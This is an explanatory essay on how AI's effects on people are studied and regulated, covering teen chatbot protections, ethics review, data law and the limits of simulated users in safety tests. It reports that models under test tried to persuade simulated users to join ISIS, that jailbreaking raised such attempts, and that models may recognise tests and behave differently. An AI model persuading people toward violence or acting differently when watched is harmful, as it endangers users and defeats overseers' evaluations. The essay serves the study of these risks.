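On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched a version of its chatbot for users aged 13 to 17. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically moves people to this version if they give an age in that range or its software estimates that they are under 18. The announcement doesn't describe a parental consent step. Parents who link their account to their child's can set quiet hours, manage some settings and receive alerts in a few high-risk situations.

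Automatic placement is easy to defend, since teenagers were already using ChatGPT and the new version adds protections, such as reminders to take breaks and rules against romantic language and encouraging emotional dependence. Waiting for parents to agree could have left some teenagers without these protections. But this doesn't show that the protections work. OpenAI says that its early evaluation of tools like Study Mode, which guides students through problems, found promising gains in performance, but the announcement gives no figures. The company has also begun publishing tests of how its models answer under-18s on sensitive subjects, but those tests don't measure how the answers affect teenagers.

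Three weeks later, the company offered $5 million for independent research on how AI affects this age group. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) requires applicants who study minors to explain their ethics review, how they will obtain consent, assent and, where appropriate, parental consent, and how they will respond if a teenager reveals harm or immediate danger. OpenAI's experts and advisers choose the projects. OpenAI planned to notify the winners by 13 November and expects an update in the first quarter of 2027, which leaves little time for ethics review, recruiting families and collecting data.

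Suppose one of these teams wants to know whether break reminders reduce late-night use. It would have to pass ethics review and then get agreement from the teenagers and usually their parents. OpenAI could switch the reminders off for a random half of its teenage users and compare how much each half uses the product late at night. The academic team couldn't easily run that comparison even with everyone's permission, because it doesn't control the product. The call for proposals offers money but doesn't mention access to OpenAI's data or special accounts like those in the MIT trial.

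Many people want to do such research. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) reports more than 1,000 applications for an earlier programme worth up to $2 million. The company encourages recipients of the teenage research grants to publish but doesn't require it. They must send OpenAI a final report, so the company will see results that the public may not.

### What still binds a company

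Data-protection law applies to product tests as well as research, so a company that tests two versions of a chatbot on European users must follow the GDPR. But the GDPR regulates how the company handles data more than how it changes the chatbot. A company could make its chatbot more flattering for half of its users and still handle every record lawfully.

Data-protection law also sets different age limits from research ethics. The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires parental consent for collecting personal data from children under 13, which helps explain why many services start at that age. Under the GDPR, when an online service relies on consent to process the data of a child under 16, a parent must give or authorise that consent, though countries may lower the age limit to as low as 13. In either case, a 16-year-old can usually use a chatbot without a parent's approval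 but would normally need it to join a study of the same chatbot.

Consumer law is less precise. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. After the Facebook experiment, Grimmelmann and another law professor, Leslie Meltzer Henry, urged the FTC to protect consumers from similar research. MediaPost quotes their argument that a company that doesn't disclose its research is omitting something a reasonable consumer would consider important when choosing a service. If the FTC or a court accepted this argument, a company might have to disclose its experiments, but not necessarily have them reviewed.

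The same professors argued that Facebook and OkCupid had also broken federal and Maryland laws on research with people. Both companies denied wrongdoing, according to *Was Facebook’s Secret Experiment Illegal?*, a page from the University of Maryland's law school. Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users* replied that this reading of Maryland law would make very basic experiments and product changes legally risky in many industries. That is a serious practical objection, though a law could exempt trivial tests and still cover attempts to change people's emotions.

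Regulators can demand evidence that companies don't publish. SmarterArticles' *The Experiment Already Running* (2026) reports that in September 2025 the FTC ordered OpenAI, Meta and five other companies to provide information about their chatbots. The orders covered statistics on sensitive conversations with minors and the protections the companies had tested, broken down by age group.

University researchers and parents can't find out how many tests a company has run on teenagers, whether it measured harm as well as use, or whether it dropped a safeguard because people spent less time with the chatbot. The dispute over HH became public largely because the release went badly and employees talked to reporters. Outsiders could examine the News Feed experiment because the researchers published it. Facebook would probably have avoided most of the criticism if it had kept the results private.

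## Can simulated people replace real ones?

A language model can play the user when outsiders can't experiment on a company's users, or when a study would require researchers to harm a volunteer. These simulated users are useful for finding out what a chatbot will say. They are much less reliable for predicting how people would respond, and the error depends partly on which model plays the person.

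### What will a model try to talk someone into?

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) tests whether leading models would try to persuade someone to join a terrorist group or attack strangers. The paper describes experiments on people as often impractical, expensive or "ethically infeasible" for such topics, and notes that the Zurich experiment on Reddit caused serious ethical concern even though it avoided the most dangerous subjects. Its test therefore uses models as both the persuader and the person being persuaded.

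The test uses 600 statements, divided equally between harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and plainly harmful acts. For each statement:

1. One model plays a person who doubts or rejects it, with a starting belief of at most 20 out of 100.
2. The model under test receives an instruction to persuade that person, and the two exchange messages.
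3. A third model judges whether the tested model's latest message was an attempt to persuade. Another check picks out refusals.

Many models frequently tried to persuade simulated users on harmful topics. When a simulated user objected to joining ISIS because violence only causes more suffering, Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested that peaceful methods might be too weak to end the injustices the user cared about. Jailbreaking, or bypassing a model's safeguards, made some models more likely to try.

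Kowal and colleagues count attempts to persuade rather than changes in belief. A message that fails with one person may work on another, and an AI can easily try it on thousands. Their software can ask the simulated person for an updated belief after each turn, but they report no results from this. The test therefore can't show how many real people the AI would have persuaded.

In this test, compliance is stronger evidence than refusal. A model that argues for ISIS to a simulated audience has still shown that it will make the argument, whereas a model that refuses may have recognized that it was being tested. OpenAI's research suggests that models can easily recognize conventional tests. The models were also instructed to persuade, so the results don't show whether any of them would secretly persuade people without being told to.

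Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, also simulated both sides of the conversation, to test whether chatbots use persuasive techniques without being asked. They turned 40 Reddit posts into opening questions about marketing, politics, mental health and things people wanted explained. A model playing the user then responded in one of 15 styles, such as venting or arguing. They prompted the simulated user and the chatbot separately, so that only the user received an instruction to argue. They tested five chatbots with and without instructions to be persuasive, for a total of 6,000 conversations.

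All but three of 7,657 chatbot replies contained at least one persuasive technique, compared with 63.4% of 372 popular Reddit comments on the same posts. But the techniques include logical argument and encouragement, so the near-100% figure is weak evidence of manipulation. The differences between topics are more informative. Encouragement appeared in 53.1% of replies about mental health, compared with 19.6% overall.

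The mix of techniques changed little with the simulated user's style, so a more realistic user might not have changed the result much. Like the ISIS test, the study examines what the chatbot writes and can't show how its words would affect a reader.

### Do simulated people change their minds like real ones?

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) tracked people's beliefs during conversations with GPT-5. American participants discussed statements such as "Social media are making people stupid", and GPT-5 argued against whichever side they leaned towards. In the standard version, participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before the conversation, after each of GPT-5's four messages, and at the end. The researchers analysed 255 conversations in all. When they grouped the people whose ratings they had tracked,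 44 had barely changed their ratings, while 40 had changed them a lot early on and then gone part of the way back.

The researchers then built three simulators. The first was a language model simply told to play the person. The second's prompt also described how the relevant beliefs fit together. The third used a Bayesian network, which is a set of linked beliefs with a probability for each. When a message arrives, a model splits it into claims, and each claim raises or lowers the probability of the beliefs it concerns. The size of the change depends on the claim's relevance and on whether the simulated person responds more to logic, emotion or authority. A model then writes a reply that fits the new probabilities.

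A language model rated how human conversations looked, using 50 from real people and 50 from each of three simulators. Real people's conversations scored 80.0 out of 100, the Bayesian simulator's 81.3, and the other two simulators' 64.7 and 64.2. Because a model did the judging, these scores don't prove that the Bayesian simulator behaves like a person. In a small test of how well the simulators predicted the beliefs of real people with similar starting points, all three had nearly the same average error (0.143 to 0.145).

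People also have difficulty judging whether simulated users are realistic. *VERA-MH* (2026) describes a safety test for mental health chatbots in which simulated users talk to the chatbot. Clinicians have rated these conversations for realism, but the paper warns against relying on the ratings, because clinicians may mostly know transcripts of talk therapy, and people are usually more direct with a chatbot than in therapy.

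The differences between the three simulators were clearer when the persuader only repeated that the statement was true, or false. Repetition shifted the plain simulator's belief more than GPT-5's arguments did. In one conversation about internet censorship, repetition shifted it by 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1, and GPT-5 shifted it by 0.003. When the researchers ranked this repeater against five leading models, it came second with the plain simulator, first with the one that had the extra description, and last with the Bayesian one. They didn't test the repeater on people, but a stranger who says one sentence four times is unlikely to persuade people more than most leading models do.

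*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models on older posts from r/ChangeMyView, the forum in the Zurich experiment. The test used 3,016 pairs of replies to the same post, where only one reply in each pair had earned a delta, the forum's mark for changing someone's view. The models played the poster and judged, in that role, whether each reply had changed their view. They were wrong between 41.1% and 46.1% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

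Simulated posters would have been a poor replacement for the Reddit users in the University of Zurich's experiment. Replies with new material did better with real posters but worse with simulated ones. Some real posters may have changed their minds without awarding a delta, or never read the losing reply, which would make even a good simulator look bad, but that doesn't easily explain this difference. The models also gave less weight to emotional appeals than people did, so using them to test emotional manipulation could underestimate the danger.

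Simulated people can be better at comparing models overall than at predicting individual judgements. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries talked to four models without knowing which was which. GPT-4o then simulated each person, using a profile that person had provided two years earlier. The simulated participants reproduced the broad ranking of the models, but they predicted individual judgements far less well than people's own consistency would allow. They also talked about different topics from the real participants and were more influenced by where a response appeared.

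That study also shows that experiments with real people need not be very expensive. Its 530 participants earned £12 an hour and took 52 minutes on average, which comes to about £5,500 before recruitment fees and staff time.

### Which safety conclusions would be wrong?

Simulated people tend to be too agreeable. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators, all playing airline and shop customers in the same 165 tasks with the same AI agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. The simulators tended to give more information at once and to politely try something else when the conversation went badly, whereas people complained. GPT-4o, one of the simulators, was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people.

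If simulated patients do the same, a medical chatbot could pass a safety test because the simulated patient lists every symptom, then give dangerous advice to a real person who forgets to mention chest pain. Zhou and colleagues say their findings may not extend to clinical conversations, so researchers would have to test this separately.

Simulated people can also be too articulate, know too much, and object at different rates than real people. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) used real conversations from the public WildChat collection in which the chatbot had clearly challenged or endorsed a user's belief. Models then wrote the user's next message. Among real users who replied, 20.5% objected after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. The main simulator, based on a GPT model, objected 27.1% of the time in both cases.

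That simulator responded mainly to whether the chatbot was right. When the chatbot endorsed a belief that another model judged wrong, the simulator objected 58.1% of the time, while real users objected 12.2% of the time. One user argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the chatbot agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, while the simulated user explained what was wrong with it.

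This could ruin a test of whether a chatbot encourages delusions. A simulated user who is supposed to think he is a prophet might correct a chatbot that agrees with him, which would keep the conversation from escalating and lead the tester to wrongly conclude that the chatbot was safe. Another GPT simulator and two Claude simulators came closer to the real difference between how users respond to challenges and to endorsements, but all three objected too often overall.

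Simulated people can also be too uniform. *The Average Patient* (2026) examined 17 models that filled in questionnaires as psychiatric patients, and found that their answers varied 1.5 to 11 times less than those of real people with the same total score. Among real people with high scores on a standard depression questionnaire, 10% to 15% of answers were "not at all", compared with at most 4.5% for the models, which reported nearly every symptom.

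People are much better than the models at pretending to be patients. Students who were asked to fake the effects of an injury for a tuition discount answered "not at all" about 90% as often as injured students with the same scores, while the models did so at most 37% as often. An AI system that assesses patients could therefore do well with simulated ones without showing that it can tell which symptoms someone doesn't have.

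Tests with uniform simulated users can also miss harm to a minority. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated shoppers were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. Such tests could therefore suggest that a chatbot is safe for everyone when it is not safe for those groups.

Simulated people also have nothing at stake. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) examines 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in a conversation, a model wrote the customer's next message. Among customers who never paid, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. Real customers said they were busy and stopped replying, while simulated ones asked about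 the price.

Telling the simulator that it could lose interest didn't solve this. It acted bored more often, but too often when playing customers who did buy, so it became less accurate for them. A safety team using such a simulator could conclude that high-pressure tactics are the most dangerous kind of persuasion, even though many real people would leave when faced with them.

Simulated users also lack a history with the chatbot. In these comparisons, the model playing the person had at most a profile, instructions or part of one conversation. Some people in the study of chatbot delusions had exchanged tens of thousands of messages. If simulated users show no sign of dependence on a companion chatbot after 20 messages, that is very weak evidence that a real user would show none after six months.

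### When the ranking is right and when it reverses

Suppose a company wants to know how many patients in 1,000 would stop taking a prescribed medicine because one of its models talked them into it, and wants this figure for each model. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Real patients | Simulated patients |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 10 |
| Model B | 60 | 15 |
| Model C | 22 | 20 |
| Model D | 49 | 10 |

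If the company is choosing between A and B, the simulator correctly ranks A as safer. But suppose the company refuses to release any model that would persuade more than 20 patients in 1,000. Both models pass in simulation when they should fail, and the simulator understates the harm from B by a factor of four.

The simulator ranks models C and D in the wrong order because its patients are too alike. Suppose 900 of the real patients are doing well and 100 are in a crisis. Model C persuades 2% of the first group and 4% of the second, a total of 22 people. Model D persuades 1% of the first group and 40% of the second, a total of 49. If all 1,000 simulated patients are doing well, C persuades 20 of them and D persuades 10. The company would therefore choose D, which does more than twice as much harm to real patients.

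*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* found that human persuaders did better than OpenAI's o3 model when the target was simulated, but worse when people played the target. Persuaders had to get the target to choose a particular policy by revealing the right facts, without being told what the target knew or wanted. The simulated target was a programmed bot that responded only to relevant facts and never volunteered information. Human persuaders succeeded with it 29% of the time, and o3 6% of the time. When people took the bot's place and followed values the researchers had assigned, human persuaders succeeded 34% of the time and o3 51%.

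The difference with human targets wasn't statistically significant, so it doesn't establish that o3 was better. The researchers also built the bot to isolate one skill, planning around what someone else knows and wants, rather than to imitate a person. But anyone using it in place of people would have concluded that o3 was a very poor persuader.

### Where simulation is worth using

Simulation is good for screening. A team can try hundreds of topics on a dozen models in the time it takes to recruit participants for one experiment, then use people for the cases that matter most. Zhou and colleagues similarly recommend using simulators for broad comparisons of agents, repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people, and reporting whether the ranking and main conclusions stay the same.

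A second advantage is that a researcher can restart a simulated conversation from the same point and change one sentence. A real person would remember the first version. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) gives the difficulty of repeating comparisons with people as one reason for simulating them. It also warns that a simulated user can sound natural while approving broken work, so a convincing transcript isn't enough to show that the simulator behaves like a real user.

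Repeating a test exactly also requires access to the same simulator. Huang couldn't hold the versions of the models behind the simulated users constant. In Seshadri and colleagues' tests, changing the model that played the user altered an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Running a test with several simulators can reveal this dependence, but all of them may misrepresent people in the same way.

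The case for simulation is strongest for topics that nobody should test on people, such as recruitment to a terrorist group. But for those topics, researchers can't check the simulation by repeating even a small part of the test with real people. They could check that a simulator predicts donations to charity and then use it for recruitment, but a simulator that accurately predicts who gives away a pound might not predict who joins ISIS. For such topics, simulation is best used to find models that will attempt such persuasion, so that developers can fix them without first measuring how many people they would convince.

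Simulators may improve, but Zhou and colleagues found that general ability did not reliably make a model more like a real user. Information about real people seems to help more. *SimulatorArena* (2025), which compares simulators with 909 conversations from 107 people, reports that detailed user profiles make simulators more realistic. In simulated interviews, giving a model a real patient's pattern of symptoms restored half to two thirds of the missing variation.

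Better simulation therefore still depends on people agreeing to take part in studies or on researchers having lawful access to their data. The matchmaking conversations were valuable because they recorded what customers actually decided, and Chen has made their release subject to a privacy review.

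## Do the rules skew the evidence on AI safety?

Researchers use simulated users partly because studying real people is difficult. If ethics and data-protection rules cause much of that difficulty, they may skew the evidence on AI safety towards simulations and companies' own studies. This claim depends on three premises:

1. Studies with people make up only a small share of the evidence on AI safety.
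2. The rules are a material cause of this, so noticeably more of these studies would take place without them.
3. The missing studies would have changed what people believe about AI's risks.

Studies with people seem scarce, and they can change conclusions. But lack of time, money and training probably explains more of the shortage than the rules do. The rules matter most for a few kinds of study, such as those involving covert persuasion, children or a risk of serious harm.

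### Are studies with people scarce?

The rules probably do skew the evidence, but good recent counts of which experiments get run are hard to find. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) argued that researchers need to study how a model affects its users as well as test it in isolation. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) reported that most safety evaluations judged a model's individual replies to prompts written by researchers. Both papers predate the large persuasion trials of 2026, so they describe an earlier state of the field.

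*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists nine public tests of whether language models make people more capable of causing harm. Eight came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Meta. Four gave no sample size, and the other five were small, with 24 to 100 participants or, in one case, 15 teams. Data were available for only one. The list shows how little public evidence there was by January 2026, but it doesn't show what share of safety tests involved people, because it leaves out tests without them.

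Much larger studies have since appeared. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a test of whether an unreleased model helps non-experts with tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers invited over 7,000 people, and more than 2,000 registered. After vetting, 527 usable teams remained.

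Different definitions make counting harder. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) counts interviews and surveys, as well as experiments, as research with people. Someone else might also count red-teamers and raters, who are often not research subjects. The word "uplift" is also ambiguous. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI has used it for improvements between model versions, which need not involve participants. Another survey, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), scores how much detail companies and outsiders report about seven kinds of social impact, not how often they study people.

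The NeurIPS conference checklist could provide a better count. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) reports that authors answer "NA" to the checklist's question about ethics review if their paper involves neither crowdsourcing nor research with human subjects. A researcher could count each year's safety papers with any other answer, but would have to read them to separate real studies of people from projects that only paid people to label data.

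Some of the best evidence so far comes from a survey by Bo and colleagues of 93 people working on AI safety and ethics. In every discipline they compared, and for every kind of method they asked about, researchers valued studies with people more than they practised them. Valuing a study takes less effort than running one, and Bo and colleagues recruited most participants through one conference and their own networks. But technical researchers also reported this gap, although they do fewer such studies than researchers who focus on AI's effects on society.

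### How much of the shortage do the rules explain?

Bo and colleagues also asked people to rate how much various obstacles had affected their research, from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact). The table gives average ratings for all respondents and for the technical researchers.

| Obstacle | Everyone | Technical researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of time | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Lack of funding | 2.3 | 2.1 |
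| Lack of participants | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Lack of collaborators | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Uncertainty about methods | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Complying with ethics rules | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Effect on publication | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Sociotechnical researchers, who study AI together with the people and institutions around it, rated ethics compliance at only 0.67. They do the most research with people, so the group with the most experience of ethics review seems to mind it less than technical researchers do. Perhaps review looks more daunting to people who haven't been through it. But sociotechnical researchers may run more low-risk interviews and surveys, and people who couldn't get their studies approved may have moved to other work.

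The averages could understate the effect of the rules. Ethics review takes up some of the time researchers say they lack, and one interviewee said that waiting for approval can interrupt a project. Rare but severe cases also barely move an average. If 5 researchers in 100 had abandoned a study because of the rules and answered 4, while the other 95 averaged 0.8, the overall average would still be just under 1.

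Money is a more obvious obstacle. One interviewee lost a grant and had to give up a fully planned study of how people's brains respond to working with AI, which would have cost about $300,000. Another estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. These are two people's estimates, and the brain study was unusually expensive. PRISM-X paid the 530 people who compared chatbots only about £5,500 in total.

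Many AI researchers also lack training in behavioural research, and some have supervisors who discourage it. One student told Bo and colleagues that their adviser wanted only to improve benchmark scores and build more capable AI. The student planned to work on other questions too, while making the PhD look like ordinary AI research. Another researcher, who works on theory, feared that colleagues would dismiss her studies of people as "woman" research. Researchers who want to learn also have little guidance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* argues that the field has almost no established standards for testing advanced AI, and offers 33 guidelines in response. It notes that STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, leaves out randomised trials with people.

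Researchers also depend on companies for the models they test. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running experiments on how AI affects people's performance. One interviewee's team had designed a cybersecurity study around models that could run code. A later update made one of these models refuse far more requests, and the team could no longer use the old version. Of the 16 studies the interviewees discussed, three were not expected to be published because of commercial secrecy or security concerns, so some studies with people are missing from the public record even though they were run.

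Ethics review is not among the ten challenges that Paskov and colleagues identified. This is weak evidence that ethics review rarely matters, because they asked mainly about methods and interviewed only people whose studies had gone ahead.

Medical researchers also face strict ethics review. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) found 274 randomised trials of people making decisions with an algorithm's help, and 54% of them were in medicine. So strict review doesn't by itself prevent a field from running many trials, though medical researchers have advantages that most AI safety teams lack, including staff who know how to run trials.

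About three-quarters of the 274 trials took place in a laboratory or used invented cases rather than real decisions. The rules may have encouraged this, since a doctor's mistake about an invented patient hurts nobody, but invented cases are also cheaper. Only 51 trials examined whether the algorithm's effect changed with repeated use or persisted after people stopped using it, although every trial included someone who had used it more than once. Ethics review is unlikely to explain most of this gap, because these researchers already had participants and had run their studies.

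The rules probably have a larger effect on studies of users' conversations. For example, privacy restrictions kept Sharma and colleagues from following users from one chat to the next. Such restrictions also make it harder for companies to share transcripts with outsiders. But companies have commercial reasons to keep transcripts private, so much of this research would probably stay in-house even without data-protection law.

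### Access to a review board

Researchers can have difficulty with ethics review even when no board rejects their study. Bo and colleagues report that non-profits and companies often have no formal system for reviewing research on people, which makes such research harder, particularly when the risks are high. A policy manager at one non-profit gets around this by funding student fellowships at universities, where a board can review the work.

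Researchers who aren't legally required to seek approval may still want it, for instance to get a second opinion on a risky design. They can pay a commercial board, but the fee is a bigger burden for a small project than for a large company.

*Science Is the Thing* (Morris, Jussim and colleagues, 2025) argues that universities often overreach when they review research that the federal rules don't cover. For example, it criticizes Rutgers University's review board for telling social scientists without federal funding to stop recruiting once they reach the number of participants in their approved plan. By 2006, at least 174 institutions had declined to promise the government that they would apply the federal rules to research it didn't fund. If such an institution still requires review of that research, the burden comes from the researchers' employer rather than the Common Rule.

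### Is review too slow for AI research?

There is little public data on how long review boards take to review AI studies, and most of the available stories come from other fields. In 2006, Morris wanted to take part in his own brain-scanning study at Indiana University so that his students could watch. He submitted the paperwork before the spring semester began and got approval after it ended. One of the board's questions, how he would obtain consent from himself, was ridiculous, but the study did involve intravenous alcohol and a scan that uses a radioactive substance. A short experiment in which adults argue with a chatbot about taxes is less risky and should usually qualify for a much quicker decision.

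A delay matters more when the models under study keep changing. Vaccaro and colleagues say that leading models advance "week to week", while large studies of harmful uses can take months to plan, run and analyse. Suppose a company releases a new model every two months, and a study takes ten months from first plan to finished paper, including six weeks of ethics review. Five new models will appear in that time. Without the review, the study would take about eight and a half months and four new models would appear, so the results would still describe an old model.

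Board review can delay researchers who want to switch to a newer model halfway through a study. Morris and colleagues say boards have to approve even minor changes to a study's plan before researchers can make them. When Morris replaced an old brain scanner with a new one of the same kind, he had to submit a change to his board at Yale. An AI team might have to submit a change and wait for approval every time it wants to use a new version of a chatbot.

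Even with immediate approval, researchers can't rerun a study with people as easily as they can rerun a benchmark. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said reviewers had asked for results from other models, which would have meant recruiting a new group of participants for each one. Ethics review makes repeating these studies harder still.

### Studies that leave no record

The strongest evidence about the rules would be a list of all the studies that boards had refused or changed, but the US has no such national record, and boards usually make these decisions in private. Studies that researchers never submitted leave even less evidence.

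Most of what outsiders know about how the rules affect experiments comes from remarks in published papers. Kowal et al. and Akbulut et al., for example, gave ethical reasons for their designs, and Vaccaro et al. write that trials of malicious tasks face "serious ethical constraints". Such remarks are good evidence that ethics influenced a design, but they don't show that a review board would have rejected the alternative, because authors rarely say whether they asked one.

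They also don't show whether the rules or the researchers' own consciences ruled out an experiment. If a researcher would refuse to try recruiting people to ISIS whatever the rules were, ethics review isn't what prevented that experiment. And authors have some reason to emphasise ethics, because it sounds better than saying that simulated users were cheap and convenient.

Counting these remarks could therefore overstate the effect of the rules, since some authors would have got approval or wouldn't have run the study anyway. It could also understate the effect, because a team that switches to a safer topic after a colleague says "the board will never allow that" may not mention the switch in its paper.

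Successful applications are much easier to find than studies that teams gave up on. Boards have approved large persuasion trials, including some that hid information from participants, and eight weeks of virus-laboratory work by novices. These examples show that research-ethics rules don't prevent serious safety studies in general, but not how many other teams gave up.

### Would the missing studies have changed conclusions?

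Studying people can lead to different conclusions from testing a model alone. *ChatBench* (2025) compared how well AI answered a set of questions by itself with how well people answered them with its help. The two methods led to significantly different conclusions across subject areas and models.

Bo and colleagues give an older example from research on explaining AI decisions. Researchers developed ways to show users why a system had made a recommendation, assuming this would help people work with it. Later experiments found that explanations could make people rely on the system too much and make worse decisions. Checking only whether the explanations were technically accurate would not have revealed this.

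But these studies did take place, so they show the value of research with people in general rather than of the studies that the rules prevent. A board is most likely to object to studies that involve deception, vulnerable participants or serious risks, and such studies could be more or less informative than the average one.

The Zurich experiment is a rare example of a study that a strict board would probably have refused. Trials with consenting participants have since provided much better evidence that AI can be persuasive. Asking for consent makes it harder to learn whether ordinary people notice covert bots, so the experiment did address a question that other studies miss. But its flaws make it weak evidence even on that question.

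The missing studies, if run, might also make AI look less dangerous. Eight weeks of covert argument from a chatbot barely moved people's political views, and novices with AI did no better than those without it at completing the core virus-laboratory tasks. Someone relying only on tests of what models can write might have expected larger effects in both cases. So even if the rules skew the evidence, it's unclear whether they make AI look too safe or too dangerous.

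### Some studies should stay missing

A missing study is a loss only if someone should have run it. Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can persuade people with epilepsy to stop taking their medicine. The most convincing experiment would count how many stopped, and some of those who did could have seizures. A review board would be right to refuse this study, however useful the results might be.

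A critic could reply that chatbots already give dangerous advice to people who never agreed to be in a study, and that refusing to measure the harm allows it to continue. This is a good reason to research the problem, but not necessarily to run that experiment. Researchers could instead have half of a group of volunteers keep using their usual chatbot and give the other half a version with better safeguards. If the second group has fewer problems, the difference shows how much harm the safeguards prevent, and nobody has received a more dangerous chatbot than before. This method can't measure the effect of a chatbot worse than those already in use, and researchers would still have to protect participants who got into difficulty.

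Protecting people can also make later research easier. After the backlash against the Zurich experiment, the university's committee promised stricter reviews, so one team's decision not to ask for consent made similar studies harder for others. Facebook's experiment on users' emotions also had a lasting effect on researchers' attitudes. More than a decade after it was published, two of the people Bo and colleagues interviewed brought it up as an ethical failure. People who learn that scientists may be lying to them online also have less reason to join a study or donate their chats, though it is hard to say how many react this way.

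These arguments don't justify every demand a board makes. Asking a scientist how he will obtain his own consent doesn't protect him, and delaying a harmless survey for months is unlikely to increase public trust in research. A fair estimate of the harm the rules do should count such delays but leave out studies that would have been wrong to run.

### How to measure the effect

Some universities require review for all research on people, while others may require less for privately funded projects. Researchers could estimate the effect of these rules by tracking privately funded safety teams before and after their university changed its policy, and comparing them with similar teams at universities whose policy stayed the same. If the rules matter, teams under the lighter policy should start more studies with people. However, there may be too few such teams for a clear answer, and a university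 that relaxes its rules might also be investing in this kind of research, which could also increase the number of studies.

A better approach would be to ask teams to record every idea for a study involving people as soon as they have it, and later what happened to it. The table uses invented numbers to show what they might report about 100 ideas.

| What happened to the idea | Number |
|---|---|
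| The team lacked money or participants | 45 |
| The team lacked time or skills | 30 |
| The team expected a board to refuse | 6 |
| A board refused | 1 |
| The team completed the study | 18 |

In this example, the rules account for only 7 of the 82 studies that didn't happen. But if all seven had gone ahead, the number of completed studies would have risen by 39%, from 18 to 25. So the rules could account for a small share of the missing studies and still greatly reduce the amount of evidence. The true effect would probably be smaller, because some of the seven teams would have run out of money or time anyway. Teams should also record how a board changed the studies it approved, since an approved study may have lost its most important part.

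Researchers could measure more directly how much the approval process hinders research by randomly assigning teams that want to study people to three groups. The first group would get free, fast review from a commercial board and help with the paperwork, the second would get a research grant of the same value, and the third would get neither. If the teams with fast review completed many more studies than those with a grant, that would suggest that slow or inaccessible review is a bigger obstacle than money. University teams could take part only if their own boards agreed to rely on the commercial one.

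Researchers could learn what boards forbid, which faster review wouldn't show, by sending the same several realistic but borderline proposals to many boards that had agreed to take part. One proposal might test covert persuasion on a harmless topic. Researchers could then see how often boards refused, what changes they asked for, and how much the decision depended on which board reviewed the proposal.

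To find out whether the additional studies mattered, the researchers could ask safety experts to predict the results and recommend safeguards, then ask for their recommendations again after they had seen the results. If the teams with fast review completed more studies but the experts' recommendations hardly changed, the rules would be reducing the amount of research without doing much to distort safety decisions.

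## What reforms have been proposed, and what would each change?

The reforms with the most official backing would mainly help studies that already face few obstacles. The US government plans to exempt more low-risk research from ethics review, and EU lawmakers are negotiating changes that would make it easier to use personal data for AI. Neither would do much for a trial of covert persuasion or an outside audit of private chats. Shared review boards, panels of volunteers and secure access to companies' data would help those studies more but have less government support.

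### The planned revision of the Common Rule

HHS says in its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* that it is considering a simpler Common Rule, with possible changes such as clearer terms, wider exemptions for some low-risk research, and more flexibility over "de minimis" (trivial) changes to a study's plan. The *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* from APLU, an association of public universities, lists the revision as RIN 0937-AA16, at the "Proposed Rule Stage".

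That label means HHS is working on a proposal, not that it has published one. The government released the agenda containing the plan on 3 July 2026, according to LeadingAge's *2026 regulatory plan and unified agenda released* (2026). *Public Policy Research Ethics Resources*, a tracker run by the research-ethics organisation PRIM&R, lists the revision as an "Upcoming Proposed Rule". Important rules normally go to the White House for review before publication. In late October, the revision was not among the 173 items listed as awaiting that review in the government's *Executive Order Review Search Results*.

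Another revision of the Common Rule could take a long time. The previous one took seven years, from a first notice in 2011 to completion in 2018 (Tsan, 2025, *Impact of the Revised Common Rule on Enhancing Human Research Subject Protections*).

The proposed reform most relevant to AI research may be the one on trivial changes to a study. At present, a single experienced reviewer can approve a minor change. If HHS let researchers make some changes without approval, a team might be able to switch to a newer version of a chatbot immediately.

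A new model probably wouldn't always count as a trivial change, because it may be more persuasive or have weaker safeguards even if the rest of the experiment stays the same. A board could probably deal with this under the current rule by approving a range of models in advance, on condition that each passes certain safety checks before participants use it.

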